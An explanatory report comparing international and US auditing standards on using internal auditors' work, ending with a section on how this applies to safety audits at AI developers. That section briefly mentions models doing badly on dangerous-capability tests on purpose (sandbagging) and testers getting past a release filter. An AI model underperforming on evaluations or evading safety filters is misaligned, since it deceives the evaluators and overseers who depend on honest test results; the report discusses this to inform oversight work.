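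The other amendment, to paragraph .27, allows external auditors to request direct assistance "except when PCAOB standards require procedures to be performed by the auditor". A footnote gives the three confirmation steps as an example. The exception isn't limited to confirmation, so if another PCAOB standard reserves a procedure for the external auditor, internal auditors won't be able to perform it as direct assistance, and AS 2605 won't need a further amendment to prevent them.

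## Checking the internal auditors' work before using it

The tests of objectivity, competence and method assess the internal audit function, which can pass them and still do a piece of work badly. The external auditor therefore also has to check the particular work it wants to use. Suppose the scanners failed at one of the eight warehouses, and the retailer's internal auditors copied the warehouse manager's figures onto their count sheet to finish by evening. The external auditor could examine their reporting line, qualifications and audit manual without discovering this.

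The external auditor doesn't have to open every internal audit file. Under paragraph 23 of ISA 610, it must check, "as a whole", the body of work that it plans to use. Under paragraph .24 of AS 2605, it must check internal audit work that significantly affects its own procedures.

### Coordinating the work

ISA 610 requires the external auditor to discuss its plans with the internal audit function. The IAASB suggests covering the timing and extent of the work, how many items the internal auditors will test and how they will choose them, and how they will document and review the results.

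Early discussion helps because some shortcomings are hard to fix later. If the internal auditors plan to recount ten shelves in each warehouse and the external auditor wants forty, they can easily agree on a number in October. By January the stock has moved, and the external auditor has to rely less on the counts or do more counting itself. The external auditor also needs to know when the internal auditors will be working if it wants to observe them.

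The external auditor should hear about significant matters that the internal auditors come across, and should tell them about matters that may affect their function. Regular contact also gives internal auditors a chance to mention suspected fraud.

Sharing plans carries some risk because the IAASB's list of topics includes materiality, and someone who knows what size of error the external auditor considers important could try to keep a loss below that size. The list doesn't include the items that the external auditor intends to recheck, and keeping those private seems wise.

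Under AS 2605, coordination is optional. The PCAOB says it "may be efficient", for example through periodic meetings or access to the internal auditors' working papers.

### Reading the reports and the files

The external auditor must read the internal auditors' reports on the work it plans to use, to learn what they did and what they found. Under paragraph 23 of ISA 610, its checks must then cover three matters:

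- Whether the internal auditors properly planned, performed, supervised, reviewed and documented the work. If a reviewer signed a stock-count file two days after the report went out, the review came too late to correct the report.
- Whether they had enough evidence to draw reasonable conclusions. Ten shelves may be too few in a warehouse with 2,000, especially if all ten held the same model of television.
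- Whether their conclusions are appropriate and their reports match the results. A softened report may come to light here.

Paragraph .25 of AS 2605 sets out similar factors, including whether the scope of the work suits its objectives and whether the audit programmes (written lists of audit steps) are adequate.

The external auditor may also question the internal auditors. But questioning them and reading the file carefully might not reveal that the stock figures were copied, because the count sheet would be complete and would match the warehouse's records for every shelf. To find the problem, the external auditor would probably have to count the stock on some shelves.

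### Reperformance

Paragraph 24 of ISA 610 requires the external auditor's checks to include reperforming some of the internal auditors' work. The IAASB considers reperformance more persuasive than asking internal auditors about their work, watching them do it or reading their files. The external auditor doesn't have to reperform work in every area, and is more likely to focus on those where the internal auditors used more judgment or the risk of material misstatement is higher.

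The four factors that limit how much of the internal auditors' work the external auditor can use also affect how much checking the external auditor must do. When the internal audit function is weaker, the external auditor uses less of its work and more thoroughly checks the work it does use.

Paragraph .26 of AS 2605 has a similar requirement. The external auditor should test some of the internal auditors' work on significant assertions and compare the results with those of the internal auditors.

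### The same items or similar ones

The PCAOB lets the external auditor either retest items that the internal auditors examined or test similar items that they didn't. Under ISA 610, the external auditor can examine similar items where it isn't possible to examine the same ones.

Retesting the same items gives the clearest evidence about the internal auditors' accuracy. Suppose they examined 60 stock write-offs and reported two approvals on each. If the external auditor re-examines 20 of the 60 and finds one with a single approval, the internal auditors made a mistake.

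The external auditor learns less about the internal auditors' accuracy from finding one missing second approval among 20 other write-offs than from finding one among the 60 they tested. The internal auditors may have been careless, or the 60 they tested may all have been approved properly. If 3% of all write-offs lacked a second approval, a random sample of 60 would contain none of them about 16% of the time (0.97^60).

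Retesting the same items can't reveal a poor or dishonest selection. If the internal auditors left out the warehouse with the worst problems, the external auditor could re-examine all 60 write-offs they had tested, agree with every result and learn nothing about that warehouse. Testing similar items could expose the problem if the external auditor includes the places the internal auditors left out.

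Sometimes the external auditor has little choice in how to check the work. The retailer's write-off forms will still be there in February, but the shelves will hold different goods. The external auditor could count a shelf in February and work back through sales and deliveries to the December figure, but any difference might come from errors in those records rather than in the December count.

The IAASB's preference for retesting the same items makes sense if the aim is to confirm the internal auditors' conclusions. If the external auditor doubts how the internal auditors chose those items, it would do better to test some of them along with some similar items the internal auditors did not test, which neither standard prevents.

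### What a clean recheck of 25 items shows

Suppose the retailer's internal auditors checked 2,000 payroll changes over the year and reported that a manager had approved each one. The external auditor draws 25 of the 2,000 at random, repeats the check and agrees with all 25 results.

If a share *p* of the internal auditors' results are wrong, the chance that 25 random items all happen to be right is (1 − *p*)^25. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

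*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

So if more than about 11% of the results were wrong, the chance of a recheck finding no errors would be less than 5%. On this evidence alone, the external auditor can't rule out roughly 225 mistakes among the 2,000 results, although the true error rate may well be zero.

| Items rechecked | Upper bound with no disagreements | Upper bound with one disagreement |
|---:|---:|---:|
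| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Neither standard sets a sample size. Under AS 2605, the extent of testing depends on the circumstances and should be enough for the external auditor to evaluate the overall quality of the work.

An 11% bound would be poor support for the payroll figures on its own, but the external auditor has also assessed the function, read the files and tested some payroll changes directly. Suppose this other evidence leaves a 10% chance that the work is poor, with one result in ten wrong, and a 90% chance that it is good, with one in a hundred wrong. A recheck of 25 items would find no errors about 7% of the time if the work is poor, and about 78% of the time if it is good. After a clean recheck, the chance that the work is poor falls from 10% to about 1%.

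With a borderline internal audit function, the external auditor might start with a 50% chance that the work is poor. The same clean recheck would reduce this only to about 8%, and reaching 1% would take 48 clean items. The IAASB gives no such calculation, but it is one way to understand why the external auditor must check more when objectivity or competence is weaker.

The table assumes a random sample from a large body of work. External auditors who follow the IAASB's guidance will often choose riskier items, so the percentages won't strictly apply to their samples. Agreement on the hardest items may be more reassuring than agreement on random ones, but auditors can't use it to estimate an error rate.

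The bound also applies only to the work the external auditor drew the sample from. If the 25 items came from five areas, with five from each, the bound for payroll alone would be 45%. ISA 610 allows the external auditor to leave some areas out of the recheck entirely, but this assumes that the internal auditors worked to the same standard in every area.

An error rate also doesn't measure how much money is involved. One wrong result in 2,000 could be a missing approval for a $10 pay rise or for an invented employee on $90,000 a year.

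### When the recheck finds a mistake

If one of the 25 payroll changes lacks an approval, the upper bound rises from 11% to 18%. The reason for the mistake is probably more informative than the new percentage. An internal auditor may have misread one name. Or the whole team may have accepted emails from a payroll clerk as managers' approvals, in which case many of the 2,000 results could be wrong. Worse still, the payroll manager may have persuaded them to ignore the missing approval, which would cast doubt on their objectivity.

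Paragraph 25 of ISA 610 requires the external auditor to reconsider both its assessment of the internal audit function and how much of the work it planned to use. After a single misreading, the external auditor might only need to recheck more of the payroll work. If it decides that nothing adequately protects the internal auditors from pressure, it must stop using any of their work, including the stock counts.

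That decision is harder to carry out late in an audit. Using the internal auditors' payroll work was meant to save 60 hours, and the external auditor might have to find those hours in the last two weeks before signing the opinion. The auditor would then have a strong incentive to treat the mistake as isolated. Rechecking early reduces this pressure.

### What the external auditor must document

Paragraph 36 of ISA 610 requires the external auditor to document:

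- its evaluation of the function's objectivity, competence and systematic approach
- the nature and extent of the work it used, and why it decided to use that much
- the procedures it carried out to check that the work was adequate.

For the retailer's payroll, the external auditor might record which 25 changes it rechecked, how it chose them and what it found. Paragraph 36 doesn't require the external auditor to keep copies of the internal auditors' working papers. That is required only when internal auditors provide direct assistance.

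AS 2605 has no documentation paragraph, so the external auditor's general duty under AS 1000 to document every audit applies. This documentation gives the engagement partner and other reviewers written evidence for the auditor's significant conclusions.

The PCAOB has cut the time external auditors of American public companies have to assemble the final audit file from 45 days after the audit report's release to 14, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The new deadline applies to larger firms for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 and to other firms a year later. One of its aims is to reduce opportunities to alter the file improperly.

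### What inspectors have found

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warned firms about recurring failures in audits of internal control, including failures to check other people's work before using it. Its examples came from the PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012), a report on eight American firms.

Inspectors found that some firms used other people's tests of controls, most often internal audit's, without a sufficient basis. Some relied too much on internal auditors in risky areas that needed significant judgment, such as revenue and the valuation of complex securities. Others didn't evaluate how internal audit had designed its tests. In one audit, the external auditors used internal audit's tests of controls over revenue but reperformed none of them. Their file also had no record of the nature, timing or extent of the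 internal auditors' testing.

In 46 of the 309 audits inspected, or 15%, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. The 15% rate rose to about 22% in the 2011 inspections. These counts cover every kind of failure in auditing internal control, and the PCAOB gave no separate count for the use of others' work.

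The report lists staff losses and workload pressure among the possible causes of the deficiencies in general. They could plausibly contribute to this deficiency, since a short-staffed firm has more reason to use internal auditors' work and less time to check it.

The PCAOB staff's update on its 2024 inspections still cites, as an example of a frequent deficiency, an audit team that used internal audit's work on higher-risk controls without evaluating whether the team had a reasonable basis for doing so.

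Inspection results have improved since then, at least at the largest firms. In 2024, inspectors judged that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion in an estimated 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* puts the rate at 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, called the latest improvement "remarkable".

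The overall rates don't show whether firms have become better at checking internal auditors' work, because a firm can fail an inspection for many other reasons. They also probably overstate how common failures are, since inspectors choose many audits for their risk. The PCAOB staff expected about 37% of the audits chosen for risk in 2024 to have a deficiency this serious, compared with about 19% of those chosen at random.

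An audit with too little evidence can still reach the right opinion. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* stresses this point and adds that only one of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, a correction of accounts the company had already published. The center represents audit firms, so it has an interest in making the findings look less serious, but its point is fair. If nobody rechecks the retailer's stock counts, the $40 million may still be right. However, the low number of restatements is only weak evidence that missing checks do little harm, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds the error.

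## How the international and US standards differ

External auditors face most of the same questions about internal auditors under ISA 610 and the US standards. Some of the answers differ, depending on whether the US audit falls under AS 2605, AS 2201 or AU-C 610.

### Four standards compared

| | ISA 610 | AS 2605 | AS 2201 | AU-C 610 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the audit | Financial statements, under international standards | Financial statements of US public companies | Internal control at US public companies | Financial statements of most other US companies |
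| Whose work the auditor can use | The internal audit function's | Internal auditors' | Internal auditors', other staff's and some third parties' | The internal audit function's |
| Number of tests | Three | Two | Two | Three |
| Ban on using work that fails | Explicit (para. 16) | Implied (.11) | Explicit (note to .18) | Explicit (para. 14) |
| Check on overall involvement | Yes (para. 19) | No | No | Yes (para. 18) |
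| Duty to tell those charged with governance | Yes (para. 20) | In a separate standard | In a separate standard | Yes (para. 19) |

AU-C 610 is the closest to ISA 610, and much of its wording is nearly identical. In one useful addition, the AICPA requires the external auditor to document its evaluation of whether it will remain sufficiently involved in the audit. ISA 610 requires the evaluation but does not list it among the items to document. Under AU-C 610, a firm that planned 195 hours of direct testing in an audit that would otherwise take 740 would have to document its view on whether that was enough.

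The lack of an explicit ban in AS 2605 probably matters little when internal auditors are clearly incompetent or compromised. A firm that relied on them would lack enough evidence for its opinion, which breaches other PCAOB standards. The difference is more likely to matter with a borderline function. Under AS 2605, the external auditor judges internal auditors in light of how much their work will affect the audit, so a mediocre team might still justify a small reduction in low-risk testing. Under ISA 610, the external auditor cannot use the work of a function that falls even slightly short of the standard's criteria.

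ISA 610 states its requirements with "shall", while the American standards mostly use "should". Under PCAOB Rule 3101, an auditor must still do what a standard says it "should" do unless it can show that an alternative achieved the standard's objective. The international standards also allow departures in exceptional circumstances. The PCAOB's standards use "should consider" for a weaker obligation, under which the auditor must think about a step but need not take it.

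Paragraph 20 of ISA 610 requires the external auditor to tell those charged with governance how it plans to use internal audit's work. The PCAOB puts this duty in AS 1301, its standard on communications with audit committees, rather than in AS 2605. AS 1301 also covers the use of the work of others in an audit of internal control. Audit committees should therefore receive about as much information under the US standards as under the international ones.

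A more substantial difference is that AS 2605 lacks ISA 610's check on the external auditor's overall involvement. AS 2605 limits reliance assertion by assertion, so an external auditor could make a series of reasonable decisions without having to consider their combined effect. The general duty to obtain enough evidence still applies, but a firm can meet it one area at a time.

### Work by people outside internal audit

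The largest practical difference is in how the standards treat work done by people who aren't internal auditors. American law requires a public company's management to assess internal control over financial reporting every year, so many people test controls at these companies. Some are internal auditors, while others work in compliance or finance, or for a consulting firm that management has hired.

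When an audit firm gives an opinion on a company's controls, paragraph .16 of the PCAOB's AS 2201 requires it to evaluate how far it will use other people's work to reduce the work it does itself. Paragraph .17 lets the firm use work by internal auditors, by other company staff, and by third parties working under the direction of management or the audit committee.

This difference affects how the external auditor can use the work of the retailer's compliance team, which checks write-off signatures each month. Under ISA 610, that check counts only as one of the company's controls. Under AS 2201, the external auditor could use the team's results directly as evidence that two people approve each write-off. The team could qualify without planning its visits by risk or reviewing its own files, but the external auditor would probably judge it less competent because its records are thin.

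Paragraph .18 of AS 2201 requires the external auditor to assess the competence and objectivity of people outside internal audit using the principles behind the factors in AS 2605. A note adds that staff whose main job is testing or compliance would normally be more competent and objective, so a compliance team would normally rate above an accounts clerk. A consulting firm may be more skilled than either, but if the finance director hired it and can dismiss it, its objectivity is open to the same doubts as that of an outsourced internal audit function.

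The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) gives the PCAOB's reasoning for AS 2201, which began as Auditing Standard No. 5. Under that standard, the lower a control's risk, the less competent and objective the people who tested it need to be for the external auditor to use their work. For controls over a specific fraud risk, the external auditor might not be able to use their work at all. ISA 610 also reduces reliance as risk rises, but it sets one minimum level of competence and objectivity for the internal audit function as a whole.

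The wider rule applies only partly to the audit of the financial statements. Under paragraph .17, the external auditor can use the compliance team's results when assessing control risk, and a lower control risk may mean less testing of the write-offs themselves. But if a compliance officer counted the stock in a warehouse, the external auditor couldn't treat the count as internal audit work under AS 2605 and skip a visit.

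The international rule still allows the external auditor to test the team's check as a control, though this may take longer than retesting some of the write-offs.

### One company under both sets of standards

Suppose the retailer lists its shares in both Hong Kong and New York. The same firm gives one opinion under Hong Kong's edition of the international standards and another under the PCAOB's standards, and the second also covers internal control. The internal auditors pass all three tests comfortably.

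For the financial statement audit, the firm would do almost the same work under either set of standards. Under both, it could cut its warehouse visits from ten to six, but it would still make the goodwill judgments itself, test the largest late sales itself, and recheck some of the internal auditors' work. The 110 hours it saved in the four areas would barely change.

The opinion on internal control makes a bigger difference. The Hong Kong audit doesn't require one, so the firm might skip testing write-off approvals and examine the largest write-offs instead. The New York audit does require one, so the firm has to test the controls that matter to its opinion. Suppose it wants evidence on 60 write-off approvals. If the compliance team is competent and objective enough, the firm might retest 20 of the team's results and use the other 40. The more permissive US rule saves the firm 40 tests,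 but it still has to do 20 that the Hong Kong audit didn't require.

Now suppose the internal auditors are skilled but unsystematic, so they fail ISA 610's third test but might still pass under AS 2605. In practice the firm would gain little from the American rule, because it also needs enough evidence for the Hong Kong opinion. It would have to make all ten visits, which would also provide evidence for the New York opinion.

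The gap between ISA 610 and AS 2605 matters most for companies that are audited only under PCAOB standards and have internal audit functions with weak methods. Even for these companies, the gap may be smaller than the texts suggest. The IIA's letter of August 2026 cites the PCAOB's observation that some of the largest firms base much of their audit methodology on the IAASB's requirements. Those firms may already be applying ISA 610's third criterion, which is whether the internal audit function takes a systematic and disciplined approach.

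### How the standards grew apart

In 1991, the American auditing profession wrote SAS No. 65, a single standard on internal auditors for every kind of audit. The PCAOB adopted it on an interim basis in April 2003, along with the profession's other existing standards. The PCAOB says the interim standards it hasn't yet updated or replaced remain in force substantially as adopted.

The PCAOB then had to write rules for the new audits of internal control, and its first attempt was cautious. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) sets out the limits:

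- The external auditor's own work had to provide the "principal evidence" for the opinion.
- The external auditor could not use other people's work to reduce its testing of the control environment, which includes matters such as management's integrity and the audit committee's role.
- The external auditor had to perform walkthroughs itself. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a transaction from its beginning to the financial reports.

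The rule on principal evidence was a stricter check on the external auditor's overall involvement than the one now in ISA 610. The PCAOB let the external auditor give more weight to its own work on the control environment than to tests of routine, low-risk controls, rather than only count hours.

The 2004 US standard already let external auditors use work by other company staff and third parties, so this difference from the international standard predates the 2007 revision. It also allowed fairly extensive use of others' work on simple controls. In one example, the external auditor could use other people's work on depreciation controls "to a large extent (perhaps entirely)" if those people were competent and objective enough. In another, the auditor could not use any results from staff who had tested controls they operated themselves.

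In 2007, the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 with Auditing Standard No. 5, now AS 2201, and dropped the requirement that the external auditor's own work provide the principal evidence for the audit opinion. The PCAOB wanted external auditors to make more use of work by competent and objective people. When assessing control risk for the financial statement audit, they could now also use such work from people outside internal audit. Others could help with walkthroughs, but only under the external auditor's supervision. AS 2201 also omits the earlier ban on using others' work to reduce testing of the control environment, although the external auditor must still evaluate that environment.

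According to the SEC notice, the PCAOB proposed at the same time to replace the 1991 text with a new standard on using the work of others, which would have covered both the financial statements and internal control. Commenters generally liked having a single framework, but some thought the board could achieve it by keeping the old standard and removing the rule on principal evidence. The board agreed, which is partly why the 1991 text survives as AS 2605.

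In 2007, the PCAOB also dropped two provisions that the IIA would probably welcome today. Under the 2004 standard, external auditors might be able to use internal auditors' work more than other employees' work, particularly if the internal auditors followed the IIA's standards. If the internal audit function reported solely to management, the external auditor was to use its work much less. AS 2201 contains neither provision. The IIA's 2026 letters don't cite the 2004 wording, although it shows that the PCAOB once valued both conformance with the IIA's standards and a reporting line beyond management.

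The international standard changed later and more thoroughly than the US one. The IAASB began revising it in March 2009 and finished in two stages, because the rules on direct assistance seemed to conflict with the accountants' ethics code. The IAASB held those rules back until IESBA had settled a new definition of "engagement team", and approved the complete standard in February 2013.

The AICPA based SAS No. 128 on the new ISA 610, and it took effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2014. It replaced the AICPA's own 1991 standard, which the PCAOB still uses with small amendments.

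### The requests for reform in 2026

The IIA has asked for a change three times in 2026. In a May letter, it urged the PCAOB to add AS 2605 to its agenda and to consider how other auditing frameworks treat internal audit. In an August letter, it asked more directly for alignment with ISA 610. It made the case again on 3 September in a letter commenting on the board's strategic plan.

The August letter answered a request for comment that the PCAOB issued on 23 June. According to the PCAOB (2026), this was the first time it had consulted the public on its standard-setting and research agendas. *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026) lists the possible projects, which included fraud, breaches of law, auditor independence, performance metrics for audit firms, and data and technology. As the IIA noted in its reply, the request listed the use of internal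 auditors among the topics that the board had not identified as potential focus areas. It also acknowledged that some commenters wanted the board to modernise the remaining interim standards.

The PCAOB updated its agendas after the consultation, as Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, reported on 1 October. It has also published a summary that maps the comments to the agendas. In late November, the PCAOB listed five current standard-setting projects:

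- comfort letters, which auditors write for the underwriters of a share or bond issue
- auditor independence
- fraud
- breaches of laws and regulations
- going concern.

The three research projects on the agenda cover data and technology, performance metrics, and communications with audit committees. AS 2605 is on neither list. The general criterion for choosing projects is where better standards could bring the greatest overall benefit.

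### Arguments for and against a new AS 2605

The best argument for reform is that most of the drafting is already done. In its September letter, the IIA suggests that the PCAOB look for subjects where the international standard and the US standard for audits outside the PCAOB's remit have both been modernised on a common basis. Internal audit is one of them. The PCAOB could start from a text that firms have used for more than a decade, which should cost less than drafting a new one.

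Alignment also fits the PCAOB's wider plans. The first goal in its *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) is to modernise standard setting, and one objective under that goal is to foster alignment with international standards. The board is already considering alignment with the corresponding ISAs in its current projects on fraud, breaches of law and going concern. It would find it hard to argue that internal audit is unsuitable for the same treatment, so it can argue only that other subjects matter more.

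The IIA is less persuasive when it argues that AS 2605 is the only interim standard whose criteria depend on an outside professional framework that has since been replaced, because most of the criteria don't depend on that framework. An external auditor still needs to know whether an internal auditor's relative manages a department that the internal auditor audits, whatever edition of the IIA's standards is in force. AS 2605 also doesn't prevent an external auditor from using the current edition as criteria.

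The institute also argues that a firm applying outdated criteria complies with AS 2605, so inspectors will find nothing wrong and the PCAOB will never see a reason to revise the standard. This is true, so a lack of inspection findings is only weak evidence that the standard works, but it isn't evidence that the standard causes harm either. Most published findings concern firms that failed to apply the existing rules, and a new standard wouldn't necessarily make those firms more careful.

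The IIA also objects that AS 2605 has no framework for evaluating internal audit work done with data analytics or AI. Suppose the retailer's internal auditors use software to scan all 2,000 payroll changes instead of testing a sample. The external auditor would need to know whether the software read the approvals correctly, but AS 2605 gives little guidance on this. Copying ISA 610, which dates from 2013, wouldn't fill the gap. The PCAOB's research on technology seems a better place to start, and the IIA asks that this question be a defined part of it.

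The main argument against a project on AS 2605 now is that other subjects should come first. Fraud and auditor independence affect every audit, while AS 2605 matters only where a company has internal auditors whose work the firm wants to use. The Center for Audit Quality and Grant Thornton emphasise those larger subjects in their summaries, and they represent the people who would have to apply the new standard. Firms are also preparing for the PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. Another change would require new training and manuals, and, judging by the two-listing example, many audits would probably look much the same afterwards.

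Simply adopting ISA 610 would also create a technical problem. In 2007, the PCAOB concluded that the factors for using other people's work should be the same in the audit of the financial statements and the audit of internal control. ISA 610 deals only with internal audit functions and requires them to apply a systematic and disciplined approach. If the PCAOB replaced AS 2605 with ISA 610 and left AS 2201 alone, an external auditor might have to reject internal auditors' work on the financial statements because it lacked such an approach, yet accept similar work on controls from the compliance team. If the board extended that requirement to control audits, firms could lose much of the flexibility it gave them in 2007.

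These objections apply more to a full rewrite than to a few targeted amendments. The PCAOB could add to AS 2605 an explicit ban on using the work of internal auditors who fail either test, like the one in AS 2201. It could also require external auditors to check that they are sufficiently involved in the audit overall, and to document the result, as AU-C 610 requires. Neither change would affect the rules on other people's work, and careful firms probably do both already.

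A third test would need more thought and a proper consultation. For that, the IIA sensibly suggests in its September letter that the PCAOB publish a plan for its remaining interim standards, with an order and expected dates. AS 2605 might come near the end of the list, but firms and companies would at least know when the PCAOB expected to reach it.

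## Internal reviewers and outside auditors at AI developers

ISA 610 and AS 2605 apply to audits of financial statements, but auditors may soon face a similar decision about reliance at AI companies. Six of these companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. AI developers already test their own models, so an external auditor will have existing results to consider. Whether the auditor could rely on them depends first on what kind of results they are and who produced them.

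### What a safety finding looks like

The findings discussed here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. For example, a developer that has just trained one might test whether it could help someone break into a company's computer network. Staff give the model 200 practice hacking tasks, and it completes 24. This is a dangerous-capability test result. Someone else can set the same tasks and compare the scores, much as they could repeat a stock count.

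But the score also depends on how hard the testers tried. The same model might complete 60 tasks with better instructions and more software tools. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, a problem that doesn't arise when auditors count stock in a warehouse.

Suppose the next model completes 90 tasks, and the developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Testers try 1,000 times to get past the filter and succeed three times. Deciding whether the filter is good enough for the developer to release the model takes judgment as well as measurements. At the testers' success rate, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would get through at least once about 95% of the time (1 − 0.997^1000). How much that matters depends on whether the developer would notice the attempts and how much damage one success could do. Developers sometimes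 set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

A developer can also check whether it followed its own rules. Several have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they look for and the protections they promise in response. At the imaginary developer, the check would cover whether staff ran the hacking tasks before release, whether the right person approved the filter, and whether the board saw the results. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that somebody needs to check because the people involved had a strong incentive to conclude that their safety measures were adequate. The frameworks it examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, committed the developers to pause if the measures were inadequate, and a pause would be extremely costly.

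In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the technical and organisational systems around them, and of governance. They expect conclusions about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards, and conclusions about governance to last longest. They estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so an annual audit would have to cover about three releases.

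### Who does the checking inside a developer

Many large companies organise this work according to the IIA's Three Lines Model. The first line makes the product and is responsible for managing its risks. In the second line, specialists in areas such as risk and compliance support and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line, and it tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

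At an AI developer, the first line produces many of the dangerous-capability test results. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it during training, and that they may play down worrying results, consciously or not. Before release, a separate team may run further tests with prompts that the model's developers haven't seen.

Some developers have also set up specialist safety groups. In Schuett's account, which covers events up to 2024, OpenAI had a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks and had announced a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which dealt mostly with its ethics principles. Anthropic had an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and Schuett suggests that internal auditors with enough technical skill could do similar work to check whether a model is deceptive.

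He found no public evidence that any frontier developer then had an internal audit function, or any other function that evaluated whether its risk management worked. He acknowledged that some might have one under another name or might not have disclosed it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' overall governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks.

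Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia probably have internal auditors, because internal audit is standard at listed companies. But auditors who review payroll and revenue may never have examined a model's safety tests.

### Which groups would count as internal audit

ISA 610 defines an internal audit function by what a group does, and the definition ordinarily excludes people with operational duties. It would probably classify the groups at an AI developer as follows.

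| Group | Its work | Internal audit function? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Train models and test them along the way | No, because they are checking their own product |
| Separate testing team | Tests models before release | Probably not, because its tests are part of the release process |
| Risk and compliance staff | Help to write the safety framework and monitor whether others follow it | Usually not, because they help to run the process |
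| Safety committee | Advises on releases or approves them | No, because it takes part in the decisions |
| Internal auditors | Tell the board whether all of this works | Yes, but only useful here if they cover safety |

The separate testing team is the most debatable entry. The developer uses the team's results to decide whether to release the model, so its work is a control, much like the weekly reconciliation by the retailer's stock controller. This holds even if the team's members had no part in building the model and know far more about testing it than any internal auditor. An outside auditor applying ISA 610 by analogy would ask whether the team tested every model and whether anyone acted on the results. If a different group reviewed those tests each year and reported to the board on their reliability, that group would look much more like internal audit.

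An internal audit function could meet the definition under any of the three staffing arrangements that Gomez and colleagues describe: entirely in-house, entirely through an outside provider, or with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

### The White House accord

The six companies that have agreed to hire auditors are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They made the commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), a two-page document signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it calls for four layers of oversight:

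1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

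The second layer is close to internal audit as accountants understand it, and the fourth gives the team a way to reach the board. If this description is accurate, an external auditor might well have internal audit work to consider using.

A later White House statement is less clear about the internal team's role. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies committed to setting up an internal team and engaging an outside auditor, both "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Monitoring models is a control, and an internal audit team would check whether that control works. A company could meet the commitment with a team that only monitors, and the external auditor would have no internal audit work to use under ISA 610's definition.

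The timetable may also leave the first external auditors with little internal work to rely on. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditor may therefore start a month before the minimum standards are in place, and before the internal team has completed any work. The first audits will probably have to draw on tests by the model developers or start from scratch. No deadline applies to the auditors' own work.

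The commitments are voluntary. According to Mascellino, President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord's reported terms include no rule about who qualifies as an auditor or how far the auditor may rely on the internal team. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful auditors from careless ones who would undercut them. The argument seems right, although an auditor has a commercial interest in making it. Accepting a developer's test results without checking them would be one of the easiest ways to offer a cheaper audit.

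### Rules in Europe and the American states

Many frontier developers have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. As Gomez and colleagues describe Commitment 8 of the code, a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The developer can choose who does the assessment, so it could use either internal audit or an outside firm. Other parts of the code call for independent outside evaluations of models, with exceptions, but these are much narrower than an audit of the company's risk management.

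California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare the risks covered by SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with those they think an audit should cover. They find that the two laws fully cover information security, partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Writing in January 2026, they expected a legally binding auditing regime to take time to build, and looked to customers, investors and insurers to put pressure on developers in the meantime.

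### Outside reviews so far

Developers already pay for some outside checks. Gomez and colleagues list evaluations by the research organisation METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and Irregular, which tests hacking ability. Developers also obtain security certificates. These checks cover particular technical claims.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access to models as ordinary users, and only a few had early or deeper access. Contracts were usually confidential, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of the published results often couldn't tell whether someone had softened or withheld a negative finding. External auditors have the same worry about an internal auditor's report.

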